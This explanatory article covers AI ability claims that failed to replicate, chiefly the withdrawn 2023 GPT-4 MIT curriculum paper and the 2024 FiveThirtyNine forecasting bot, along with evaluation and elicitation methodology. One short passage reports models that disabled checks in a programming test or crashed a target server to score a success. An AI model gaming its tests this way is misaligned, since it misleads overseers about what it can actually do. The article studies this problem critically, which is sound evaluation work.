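# Claimed discoveries of hidden AI abilities that failed to replicate

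## What counts as a discovery after release, and how one can fail

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. It gains its abilities through training on a very large body of writing, not from programmers adding them one at a time, so even the company that built it has to test it to learn what it can do. Testing starts before release and continues afterwards in universities, in government institutes and among ordinary users. A post-release discovery is a report that a model already tested or released has a previously unknown ability.

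Companies and governments use tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. If testers regularly overlook abilities, a test that finds nothing dangerous is less reassuring than it seems. But reports of overlooked abilities also come from tests, and those tests can go wrong too.

### What a test measures

Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tester puts each question into a prompt (the text the model receives), fixes some settings, marks the answers and reports an average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls all these choices together the "evaluation protocol" in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

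Most choices about how to run a test affect the score. The prompt may or may not include solved examples. Testers can usually adjust a model's reasoning effort (how much working it does before it answers), and more effort generally raises both the score and the cost. They may allow one attempt per question, or allow twenty and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. Two companies can run nominally the same model and get materially different results. Even the same model can give two different answers to the same question at the setting meant to remove randomness.

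Testers also choose how to mark the answers. A short program can mark a multiple-choice answer or a number. For explanations and other free text, testers often use a model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes consistent practices for such evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

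A score therefore describes a model tested under a particular protocol. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, concludes that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers got the model to perform. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) show how much a single setting can matter. They gave models ten to a thousand times as many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, as published tests normally allow. Scores on several benchmarks in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity kept rising well past the usual stopping point. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where most of that team works, adds that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when the limit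 was 10 million tokens or more, so a tester who stopped earlier would have recorded those tasks as failures.

### Why a null result is weaker evidence than a success

When a model completes a task, the tester learns that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a lower bound. A null result, a test in which the ability did not appear, does not establish an upper bound. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the question, refused to answer, run out of tokens, or given a correct answer in a form that the marking program rejected. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

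Asking more questions reduces the effect of chance but doesn't test other protocols. If a model fails a hundred comparable and independent tasks in a row, its success rate on such tasks is probably below 3% with that prompt and level of effort, but it could be higher with a different prompt. The better papers limit their claims accordingly. For instance, *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares labels recovered from models' internal states with labels the same models stated in words, but notes that the gap it observed does not show that the models could never state those labels under other prompts or training.

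A hidden capability is something a model can do under some conditions but did not do in the tests it was given. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability, whether by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. According to research it cites, such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

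Further training is harder to classify than other ways of uncovering an ability, because it can also install one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering brings it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Barnett and Thiergart, who are concerned with what somebody could eventually get out of a model, count additional training among the things that may turn a failure into a success. Both positions are reasonable, but a discovery made by training a model, unlike one made by rewording a question, is open to the objection that the training installed the ability.

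Null results are still useful evidence, but their strength depends on how hard the testers tried and whether more effort was still improving results when they stopped. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget. That is better evidence of a limit than a low score at one small budget, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that scores can also flatten because the protocol gives the model no useful way to use extra tokens. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, testers need only be better at elicitation than the attackers and don't have to find everything the model could do.

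### The inference from past discoveries

Developers often defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to Barnett and Thiergart, such arguments often rest on the premise that a model which did not show an ability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. Post-release discoveries supply an argument against that premise, in three steps:

1. Researchers have found abilities in models after testers had examined them.
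2. So tests miss abilities.
3. So a clean test, one that found no dangerous ability, does not show that the ability is absent.

The first step is a claim about history, supported by a list of cases. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term "capability overhang" for a situation in which models have abilities that the research community has not noticed. The second step can be read in two ways. If it means that tests sometimes miss abilities, one sound case is enough to support it. If it means that tests often miss them, it requires many cases and some idea of how many clean tests have never been overturned. The third step is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that a clean test is not proof, which few evaluators would deny, or that a clean test is hardly evidence at all, in which case a regulator who accepted it would have little reason to ask for one.

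Removing false discoveries from the list does not affect the weak reading as long as one sound case survives, but it can seriously damage the strong reading, depending on how many are removed. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have got the best out of a model, and this reason does not depend on the list.

### How a claimed discovery can go wrong

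The asymmetry between success and failure holds only if the success is real. *The Master Key Hypothesis* offers a definition that helps in seeing what could be wrong with one. A model M has an ability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where q is a question, p a prompt, m the mark for the answer, E the average over many questions and prompts, and τ the score to beat. The average has to be clearly above τ and has to survive small changes of wording. Each part of the expression can fail separately, and so can the name that somebody then gives to the result.

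In an invented example, a developer tests a new model on 100 cryptic crossword clues, in which a definition and a piece of wordplay lead to the same answer. The model gets 9 right with one attempt per clue. Six months after release, a researcher adds an instruction to separate the definition from the wordplay, allows five attempts per clue, and counts a clue as solved if any attempt is right. The model solves 62 clues this way, and the researcher announces that it can solve cryptic crosswords.

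A claimed discovery can also come from wrong marking. A model grader may pass a wrong answer because its justification is fluent, and then the 62 is partly the result of grading errors. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested marking methods from earlier studies and found problems with many of them. The content of the task influenced model graders' verdicts, simple text-matching rules were too vague, and a measure of word overlap failed correct answers for being too long. The last problem shows that bad marking can hide an ability as well as make one appear. The standard precaution is to have people mark a representative sample and compare the results. Where a program does the marking, the tested model may also exploit it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's own test records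 and found models that had switched off the checks in a programming test, or crashed a server they were supposed to break into through a specific flaw. On one internal benchmark, at least 4.8% of the records contained a success of the second kind.

**Answers that reached the model.** If the clues came from a newspaper whose solutions are online, the model may have seen them in training. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Leakage is when the answer reaches the model during the test, for example through a prompt or a search result. Hamin and Edelman call leakage "solution contamination", so the terms can be confused. In either case, the model produces the right answer without doing the work the test was supposed to require. New or private questions guard against contamination, while guarding against leakage requires checking everything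 the model could see or look up.

**Too low a baseline.** A claimed gain is measured against the baseline, which is the unmodified model's score. The researcher compares 62 with 9, but the 9 came from a single attempt. If each attempt at each clue had an independent 9% chance of success, five attempts under the old prompt would solve about 38 clues (1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38), and the instruction would account for a gain of 24 clues instead of 53. If some clues are much easier for the model than others, the figure is below 38, and the researcher would have to run the old prompt five times to find it. The choice of prompt can also make the effort unequal. A researcher who tries forty instructions on the same 100 clues and reports the best result has selected partly for luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning a protocol on the questions used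 for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends, as a starting point, holding back 20 to 30% of the questions until the tuning is over.

**The score may not measure the named ability.** Even if the marking is right, the clues are new and the baseline is fair, a model may be able to solve most of the clues from the definition alone. That would show that it can find synonyms but leave its handling of wordplay untested. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure. More clues of the same kind will not help, because the test needs clues that a solver cannot get without the wordplay.

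**A true result can be overstated.** Suppose the model does work out the wordplay in 62 of these 100 clues. The clues may all be fairly easy and by one setter, and somebody who already knew each answer picked the right attempt out of five. "Can solve cryptic crosswords" suggests that a person could hand over this morning's puzzle and get it back complete. The experiment contains no mistake in this case, and a reader of the full paper could see what it does and does not support, but the summary overstates the result.

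### Replication and reproduction

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, defines reproduction as running the original analysis again on the original data with the same code, and replication as testing the claim again with new data or an independent set-up. Computer scientists have not always agreed on these terms; as of 2019, the Association for Computing Machinery, their main professional society, used them the other way round. Vaugrante and colleagues follow the National Academies' definitions in their work on language models.

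The difference matters because a false claim can still be reproduced. Anyone who re-runs the crossword researcher's program on the stored answers will get 62 again, because the program will repeat its marking errors. The National Academies warn that an undetected error in code can be reproduced in the same way. A replication would use new clues and a separate marker. Many critics instead read the original questions and answers and mark them by hand, without attempting a reproduction or a replication. This is often the quickest way to find a fault, and it requires only that the questions and answers were published.

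A failed replication can be hard to interpret. Companies change their models, sometimes without notice, so a team repeating an experiment a year later may be testing a different model under the same name. Set-ups also differ in ways that neither team recorded. One answer is to check for each risk separately. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) has separate stages for whether a number repeats, whether a pattern holds in other families of models, and whether a comparison was fair. In that study, one apparent gain in speed disappeared once both methods ran on the same software. The National Academies conclude that a single replication, whether it fails or succeeds, does not settle whether a claim is true.

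### Four outcomes

"Failed to replicate" therefore covers at least four outcomes. A claim is refuted when none of the claimed effect remains, as when the crossword model scores 9 again with correct marking and fresh clues. It has shrunk when the effect is real but smaller than announced, as when a fair baseline reduces the gain from 53 clues to 24. It has been reinterpreted when the results are correct but the explanation changes, as when the score of 62 turns out to reflect skill at finding synonyms. It is still disputed when, for example, a second team gets 15 on new clues, the researcher objects that the team ran the model at lower effort, and nobody has yet done the test that would settle the disagreement.

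These outcomes affect the three-step inference in very different ways. A refuted claim drops off the list of overlooked abilities. A shrunken claim may stay on it, since testers still missed the smaller ability. A reinterpreted claim stays only if the ability under its new name was also unknown, and either side can count a disputed claim only provisionally. Refuting a claim removes the reason for believing that the model has the ability, but the null result is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

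## GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

In June 2023 a paper with fifteen authors reported that GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released three months earlier, could answer every question in a sample of undergraduate work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper credited the perfect score to better prompting, with no change to the model, so the prompts seemed to have brought out a hidden ability. The paper spread on Twitter within a day. Three MIT students published a critique almost immediately, and Iddo Drori, the paper's last author, withdrew it nine days after posting it.

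### The claim

For *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Florin and colleagues collected problem sets, midterm exams and final exams from 30 courses that count towards MIT's degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). The collection has 4,550 questions according to the paper's summary, which counts each part of a question separately. The course lists in the appendix total 1,680 questions, many with several parts. The team drew a random test set of 288 questions from the collection, leaving out any that relied on an image.

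GPT-4 passed 90% of the test set when given only the question. The team then added methods one at a time. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question, and chain of thought has the model reason in steps before it answers. In self-critique, the model is told to find faults in its own answer and try again, and in expert prompting it is told to answer as a particular specialist. The right-hand column below gives the reported percentages as numbers of questions.

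| Method | Share passed | Questions still failing |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.90 | about 29 |
| With solved examples | 0.93 | about 20 |
| With examples and chain of thought | 0.95 | about 14 |
| With self-critique as well | 0.97 | about 9 |
| With experts as well | 1.00 | 0 |

### How a question came to pass

A Chinese news report on the affair, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), reprinted the program that ran the test. For each question, the program was meant to do the following:

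1. It obtains a list of three experts suited to the course and the question.
2. It puts the question to GPT-4 in the role of the first expert, with no examples.
3. It calls GPT-4 again, this time as the marker. The marker sees the course name, the question, the official solution and the answer.
4. If the marker fails the answer, the program asks again with three solved examples. If that fails too, it asks with the examples and chain of thought. GPT-4 marks each new answer.
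5. If all three answers fail, GPT-4 gets two rounds of criticism. In the first it looks for problems in its previous answer and improves it. In the second it comments on "the following incorrect answer" and answers again. The program has each attempt marked and stops if one passes.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for the second expert and the third.

A question could therefore have up to five marked answers per expert, or fifteen in all. It counted as correct if any one of them passed, so further attempts could raise the total but not lower it.

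The official solution influences the prompts that ask for an answer, even though it does not appear in them. The marker's verdict depends on the solution, and the program uses that verdict to decide whether GPT-4 gets another try. In the second round of criticism, the prompt even includes a statement that GPT-4's last answer was wrong, which students are not told during an examination.

The solved examples came from the same collection as the test questions. Software turned every question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts got similar lists. For each test question, the program then used the three closest questions and their solutions as examples.

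### Why repeated marking raises the score

Suppose that GPT-4 has no chance of answering a certain question, and that the marker wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers. If the marker's mistakes are independent from one try to the next, the chance of at least one pass in k tries is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

which is 67% for five tries and 96% for fifteen. A hopeless question will probably pass, and the model has learned nothing in the meantime.

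Real tries are not independent. A marker that catches a mistake once will usually catch it again, so if GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer every time, extra tries would add little to the chance of the marker accepting it. But the program changes the prompt between tries, which encourages different wrong answers, and the marker may miss one of them.

The scores in the paper fit this account rather well. If 10% of questions fail at first and every further try gets 30% of the remaining failures past the marker, whatever the prompt, the score is 93% after the second try and 95% after the third. The two rounds of criticism take it to nearly 98%, and the ten tries with the other two experts leave less than one question failing. Zhang and colleagues reported 93%, 95%, 97% and 100%. The 30% is derived from the first of these scores, so only the later ones count as a match, and some of the new passes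 may well have been correct answers. Still, the table is no evidence that solved examples, self-critique or experts did more than the same number of plain repetitions would have. A fair baseline would have given GPT-4 the bare question fifteen times with the same marker, but the table doesn't include one.

Perfect marking would not have fixed the problem either, because 16% of the test questions were multiple-choice. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of choosing the right one within five tries, and a nearly 99% chance within fifteen.

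The appendix breaks down plain GPT-4's results on 3,825 question parts, which gives some clues about how lenient GPT-4 was as a marker. GPT-4 passed 91% of the questions with open-ended answers but only 81% of the multiple-choice ones, where guessing could have helped it. One explanation is that a wrong letter is easier to spot than a wrong explanation that sounds right, though the open-ended questions may simply have been easier. GPT-4 also passed 79% of the questions that included an image. The program for the test set sent it only text, so if the appendix figures came from similar prompts, GPT-4 got credit for problems it could see only in part.

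Later tests of model graders give mixed results. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six set-ups of recent models on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. The best correlation for total scores was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, found that the strongest commercial models did at least as well as the human benchmark without special tuning. It still advises instructors to check a grader on the exam it will mark, because the ranking of models changed between the two exams.

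### The students' critique

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three seniors in MIT's EECS department, came across the paper on the morning of Friday 16 June. By their own account they doubted its method within an hour and its dataset within two.

They found at least ten questions in the test set, about 4%, that nobody could answer from the information given. One asked for a comparison of two discs and was labelled a variation on "problem 2", but problem 2 was missing. Another depended on an interactive computer terminal that GPT-4 could not open. One entry was a statement with no question in it. An honest marker could have passed at most 278 of the 288 questions, or about 97%, so the perfect score was a sign that something had gone wrong. Another 14 questions were duplicates, identical or differing by a few characters.

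The solved examples were a more serious fault. The students wrote a short script that found the longest run of text each test question shared with each of its three examples, then divided the length of that run by the length of the shorter text. For many questions the overlap was close to complete, so the prompt gave GPT-4 the question it had to answer, or nearly the same question, with the solution attached. The structure of the dataset made this leakage likely. Parts of one question tend to share much of their wording, so a search for the most similar entries will often return the neighbouring parts.

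Leakage of this kind cannot explain the first 90%, because GPT-4 had no examples in that run. It affects the gains that came afterwards.

The students also found a bug in the code. The function for asking a question without examples expects a role and then the question, but the program supplied them in reverse order. The resulting prompt told GPT-4 that it was the exam question and asked it to answer the name of an expert. GPT-4 may still have answered the question, since its text was in the prompt. The bug does not obviously favour the model, but it means that some of the prompts behind the perfect score differed from those the paper described.

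### The partial regrade

The students then gave GPT-4 the questions again, with nothing added, and had people mark the answers. *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers*, an article in the Indian technology magazine AIM, gives an early result of 62.5% correct. An update on the students' page covers 96 answers, a third of the test set. About 58% were correct, about 32% were incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct.

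Chance alone cannot explain the gap between 58% and 90%, even though a third of a test set is a small sample. About 56 of the 96 answers were right. If GPT-4 had answered all of the other 192 questions correctly, its total would have been 248 out of 288, or 86%. Counting all the invalid and mostly correct answers as right brings this to 89%.

That argument depends on the marking, and Chowdhuri and colleagues said they could not yet vouch for it. They had not finished or double-checked the grades. They had done some of the grading themselves and given some to volunteers with doctoral-level knowledge. The volunteers had got in touch after reading the critique, so they knew which claim they were checking. Chowdhuri and colleagues published their spreadsheet and asked for corrections. The regrade also covered only the bare questions. They had run the expert prompts too and released the answers,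 but had not had time to validate them, so the regrade provides no human-marked score for the full procedure. Because they reused the original questions, with all their faults, the result is more a check on this test set than a measure of how GPT-4 would do in an MIT degree.

With those reservations, the regrade suggests that the marker was far more lenient than in the 20% example. If GPT-4 answered about 60% of the bare questions correctly, the marker must have accepted roughly three in four wrong answers for the score to reach 90%.

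### The professors' statement and the withdrawal

On 24 June three MIT professors who had co-authored the paper, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, issued a public statement. In the passage that Wccftech (2023) quotes, they say that Drori posted the paper without the consent of many of his co-authors, and after hearing of problems that he should have corrected first. The statement ends, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The use of the exam questions was also disputed. According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Solar-Lezama said that MIT's instructors had not given permission for the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had.

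Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The notice gives one reason, the lack of permission to release the data and the model trained on it. It does not mention the marking or the examples, so a reader who knows only the official record would think the paper had a copyright problem.

The professors' closing line goes further than the evidence. The students were more careful. According to 新智元, they said language models might be able to pass MIT's courses, but this paper had not shown it scientifically. A partial regrade at around 60% hardly supports a claim of near-mastery, and it leaves open how well GPT-4 could have done with honest prompts and more attempts.

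The paper provides almost no evidence of an ability that testers had overlooked. The rise from 90% to 100%, which was supposed to show what the prompts had uncovered, depended on leaked solutions and repeated marking. The model could perhaps answer three-fifths of a set of university questions with a plain prompt, a result that required no elicitation.

### An earlier perfect score

Drori's group had reported perfect scores before, in *A Neural Network Solves and Generates Mathematics Problems by Program Synthesis* (Drori, Tran and colleagues, January 2022). The researchers took 25 random questions from each of seven university mathematics courses, six at MIT and one at Columbia. They gave them to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, which answered by writing a short program for each question. The paper reports that Codex solved all of them and also scored 100% on questions from MATH,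 a benchmark built from school mathematics competitions, on which earlier methods had scored below 9%. The method largely explains these results, because when a question did not lead to the right answer, the researchers could reword it and "interactively prompt Codex until reaching the correct answer".

A version that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later that year had an automatic procedure and a lower score of 81%. Codex solved 71% of the problems without examples and another 10% with them. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) how the program determined that the first attempt had failed and examples were needed, which the paper did not explain. He thought it most likely that the program compared its answer with the recorded one. If so, the results with examples would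 have to be dropped or heavily qualified, and the score would fall back to 71%.

Davis also complained that SymPy, a hand-written algebra package, did the actual mathematics, while Codex translated the English question into instructions for it. The system could not handle proofs or questions with images. For a question that required a derivative "using the definition of a derivative", the program called SymPy's ready-made function instead. For a question about whether a series converges, the program computed something, did not use the result, and printed that the series converges, which happened to be true. Davis still found the system impressive, but criticized how the paper described it.

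Davis had to infer the use of recorded answers from an ambiguous sentence. The 2023 code clearly uses them, since the marker compares each answer with the official solution and the program tries again after a failure. The claim about the whole curriculum also predates GPT-4. In slides from January 2023, two months before OpenAI released the model, Drori (2023) described a method that "automatically graduates from MIT in Mathematics and EECS" with an A. Drori does not explain in the slides how he marked the answers, but a top grade before GPT-4's release is some reason to suspect that the procedure, rather than GPT-4, produced much of the later result.

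### How models do on university work now

The failure of the 2023 paper does not rule out strong performance by GPT-4 or its successors. Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, soon tested the same model on assessment questions from their own courses (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, 2024). According to the university's summary, *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), systems like GPT-4 can answer up to 85% of such questions correctly. That figure is a best case, and the questions were all text, mostly with closed, quantitative answers. A chatbot has also taken a complete course in aerospace engineering. Its final mark was 82.24%, slightly below the class average, according to The College Fix, a news site about American universities.

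By 2026 the scores were higher and some of the marking was much better. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from the University of Illinois, Chen, Eggl and colleagues gave six widely used models 24 real assignments from three engineering courses. To imitate a student who wants a good grade for no effort, they pasted in the question and submitted whatever came back. Twelve of the assignments asked for short written answers about numerical methods. The researchers mixed the models' answers in with student submissions, and the teaching assistant marked them without knowing who had written what. Two graduate students marked the longer algorithm questions against a fixed rubric, and the university's usual software marked the rest.

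Overall averages ranged from 93% for GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, to 98% for GPT-5-Thinking. Short written answers were the weakest category, with scores between 87% and 97%, and the errors there included faulty mathematics and methods that the course had not taught. Twenty-four assignments from only three courses are too few to represent a degree. But the design avoids the main faults of the MIT paper, since no model marked its own work and recorded solutions were not used to decide whether a model got another try.

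Questions with images, which the MIT test set left out, remained harder for a while. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that models often misread the abstract sketches in college course questions, and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 80% on those questions. In the Illinois study, most models did about as well from a screenshot as from typed text. The exceptions were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes failed to read equations or numbers in the picture.

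An MIT committee of staff and students has since spent five months studying the use of AI in teaching. In its report of 13 August 2026, it concluded that AI can already produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including proofs and programming tasks (MIT, 2026). The committee based this view on meetings, research and consultation across the university. It did not publish a marked test, and a credible solution can still be wrong. But it took the ability seriously enough to recommend that instructors move towards oral exams, semester portfolios and class conversations about work students have done at home.

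## A chatbot said to forecast better than people

On 8 September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues, writing for the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, announced "a superhuman AI forecasting bot" called FiveThirtyNine. The name plays on FiveThirtyEight, the election site founded by Nate Silver, who had recently said such forecasting was 15 or 20 years away. A proper test of a forecaster means waiting for the events, but in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024), Phan and colleagues tested the bot on events that had already taken place.

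The bot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, with a prompt and a search engine. The team had not trained the model further. If they were right, a page of instructions had brought out an ability that had gone unnoticed in four months of public use.

### The bot and its test

A user asks a question, such as whether China will invade Taiwan by 2030. Prompted to behave like an AI that is superhuman at forecasting, GPT-4o writes search queries and summarises the articles they return. It lists and weighs reasons for and against the event, corrects for negativity and sensationalism in the news, and writes down a tentative probability. It then checks that figure and gives its forecast, all within seconds.

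Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities for future events into a crowd forecast. The outcomes all dated from after October 2023, when the team believed GPT-4o's training data ended. They limited the bot's search to articles published before a certain date, to give it only the information that the human forecasters had. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the crowd.

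The bot's lead over the crowd is half the margin of error. If accuracy here means the share of questions on which a forecaster leaned the right way, the lead is about one question in 177. Phan and colleagues therefore described the bot as roughly level with the crowd, but they called it superhuman because crowds forecast better than nearly all individuals.

### The Brier score

Counting who leaned the right way is a crude measure, because a forecast of 51% earns as much as one of 99%. Most researchers prefer the Brier score, which is

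(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast costs 0.64. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 either way.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely, and says so, has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying either 100% or 60% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.20.

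Average Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A forecaster who knows only that some kind of event happens 5% of the time, and predicts 5% every time, averages 0.0475. A forecaster with equally little insight who predicts 50% for every coin toss averages 0.25. The bot's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the crowd's score on the same questions.

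On the 177 questions, the crowd scored 0.0952. The bot scored 0.0999 at first and 0.0934 after an adjustment known as Platt scaling, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field by Metaculus. Platt scaling passes every probability through a fitted curve, which might turn 80% into 88% if events that the bot rates at 80% tend to happen more often than that. The bot lost to the crowd before the adjustment and won after it. The crowd's forecasts were not adjusted. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique that appeared within days of the announcement, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if they had been.

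### How a test on past events leaks

Forecasters call a test on past events a backtest. The tester chooses a past date and tries to keep all later information from the model, but that information can leak in several ways.

News sites often update an article without changing its date. On the forum LessWrong, under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one reader tried an example from the announcement, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. He searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cut-off of 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. He first thought the team's program would have accepted the article. After a reply from Adam Khoja, one of the bot's authors, he confirmed that the program also checked the tags that record when a page last changed, but he doubted that websites fill these in reliably.

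The team did filter its results, but Paleka and colleagues consider such a filter imperfect even when it catches updated pages. Before its update, an article may have argued that the event would not happen. A forecaster at the time would have read it and perhaps been misled, but the bot avoids that mistake because the filter removes the article.

A search engine restricted to pages from before a chosen date can still leak information about later events, because it ranks those pages using more recent data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, a connection that hardly existed before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Articles that correctly predicted an event may also rank higher once it has happened. Removing this bias would require a search engine that used no data from after the chosen date.

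GPT-4o's training data may have included later events than assumed. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, pointed out that GPT-4o could identify Mike Johnson as speaker of the US House of Representatives. Johnson became speaker at the end of October 2023, an event that was the subject of a Metaculus question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November. Developers publish a cut-off date to warn users that a model's information may be out of date, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues got GPT-4o to give the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, but they concede that newspapers had discussed the visit in October and the answer may have been a guess. Training a model on the events it is tested on is a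 form of contamination, which also affects mathematics benchmarks.

The answer to a forecasting question can sometimes be inferred from when the question is used as a test. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can only score that question if the answer is already known, and because she would have turned 100 in 2026, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's own earlier dataset had resolved early in this way, though they say they cannot prove that such flaws inflated any published score.

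### The rerun on new questions

Halawi also ran the team's program himself, with its models, prompts and search, on 324 other questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. These questions were evidently harder than the original 177, since the crowd did worse on them too, but the bot's score worsened much more. A LessWrong commenter observed that the bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat somebody who answers 50% to everything.

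The rerun counts as a replication, and its later questions reduced the risk that GPT-4o had learned the answers in training. Leakage through search could still have helped the bot, so the true gap may have been larger. But Halawi reported the result in a Twitter thread rather than a paper, and another commenter wanted someone else to check the method before trusting it.

The bot scored better than a forecast of 50% on every question would have, but that baseline is easy to beat. If about 27% of the questions resolved as yes, a person who answered 27% every time would have scored 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.197, practically the same as the bot.

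A rough calculation suggests that even rare leaks could account for the original result. In the rerun, the bot's score was about 1.4 times the crowd's. At the same ratio, it would have scored 0.132 on the first 177 questions instead of the raw 0.0999. If leaks affected typical questions and reduced the bot's score on each to zero, it would take leaks on about 43 questions, a quarter of the set, to explain the difference. But a leak lowers the score far more on a question where the bot would otherwise have been confidently wrong. If each leak lowered the score on its question by 0.64, nine would be enough. A lucky choice of questions could also have produced the original result.

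### Superhuman compared with whom

The other objections concern the comparison with people and would stand even if nothing had leaked. Phan and colleagues had answered some of them in advance. By "superhuman" they meant about as accurate as the crowd, and they compared this to calling an image classifier superhuman on one benchmark even though trick pictures still fool it. They acknowledged that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent and that it did poorly on very recent events. In the LessWrong version of the announcement, they called it simply "an AI forecasting bot" and said it was superhuman in a sense similar to crowds.

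FutureSearch proposed a stricter definition, under which a superhuman forecaster should consistently beat the crowd on many randomly chosen questions from a good platform, and one that only matches the crowd is human-level. A commenter replied that this is unfairly strict, since the crowd outperforms nearly all its members. The bot met neither standard in Halawi's rerun, so the disagreement matters less here.

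A bot can also equal the crowd without any skill of its own by finding the crowd's forecast and repeating it. Metaculus publishes its crowd forecasts, and news articles sometimes quote betting odds. Paleka and colleagues would therefore rather measure how far a bot improves on the crowd's forecast when it has access to that forecast.

FutureSearch also found loose comparisons in other papers. Schoenegger and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a group of language models rivalled a human crowd, based on 31 questions. They treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. By that rule, the human crowd, which scored 0.19, was also equivalent to answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The abstract of Halawi's own paper described a system that nears the crowd, but in the main result the system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, a gap that FutureSearch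 considered large. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete. It also had to withdraw its claim that Phan and colleagues had compared the bot with five random users instead of the crowd.

Some users tested the bot by asking it related questions. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2050, which cannot both be right, since having one before 2030 also counts as having one before 2050. In a test published on Astral Codex Ten, the bot gave a 35% chance that Próspera, a private city in Honduras, would have 1,000 inhabitants in 2027, and the same chance that it would have 100,000 in 2028. Such answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompt had taught GPT-4o to reason like an expert forecaster, although a few absurd answers do not determine an average score.

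### AI forecasters in 2026

In a comment on the LessWrong announcement, someone from Metaculus invited the team to enter the bot in a live tournament and offered to pay its running costs. Metaculus had begun holding these tournaments in 2024. The bots are allowed to search the internet freely because nobody knows the answers to the questions yet. For part of each tournament, professional forecasters with strong records answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them.

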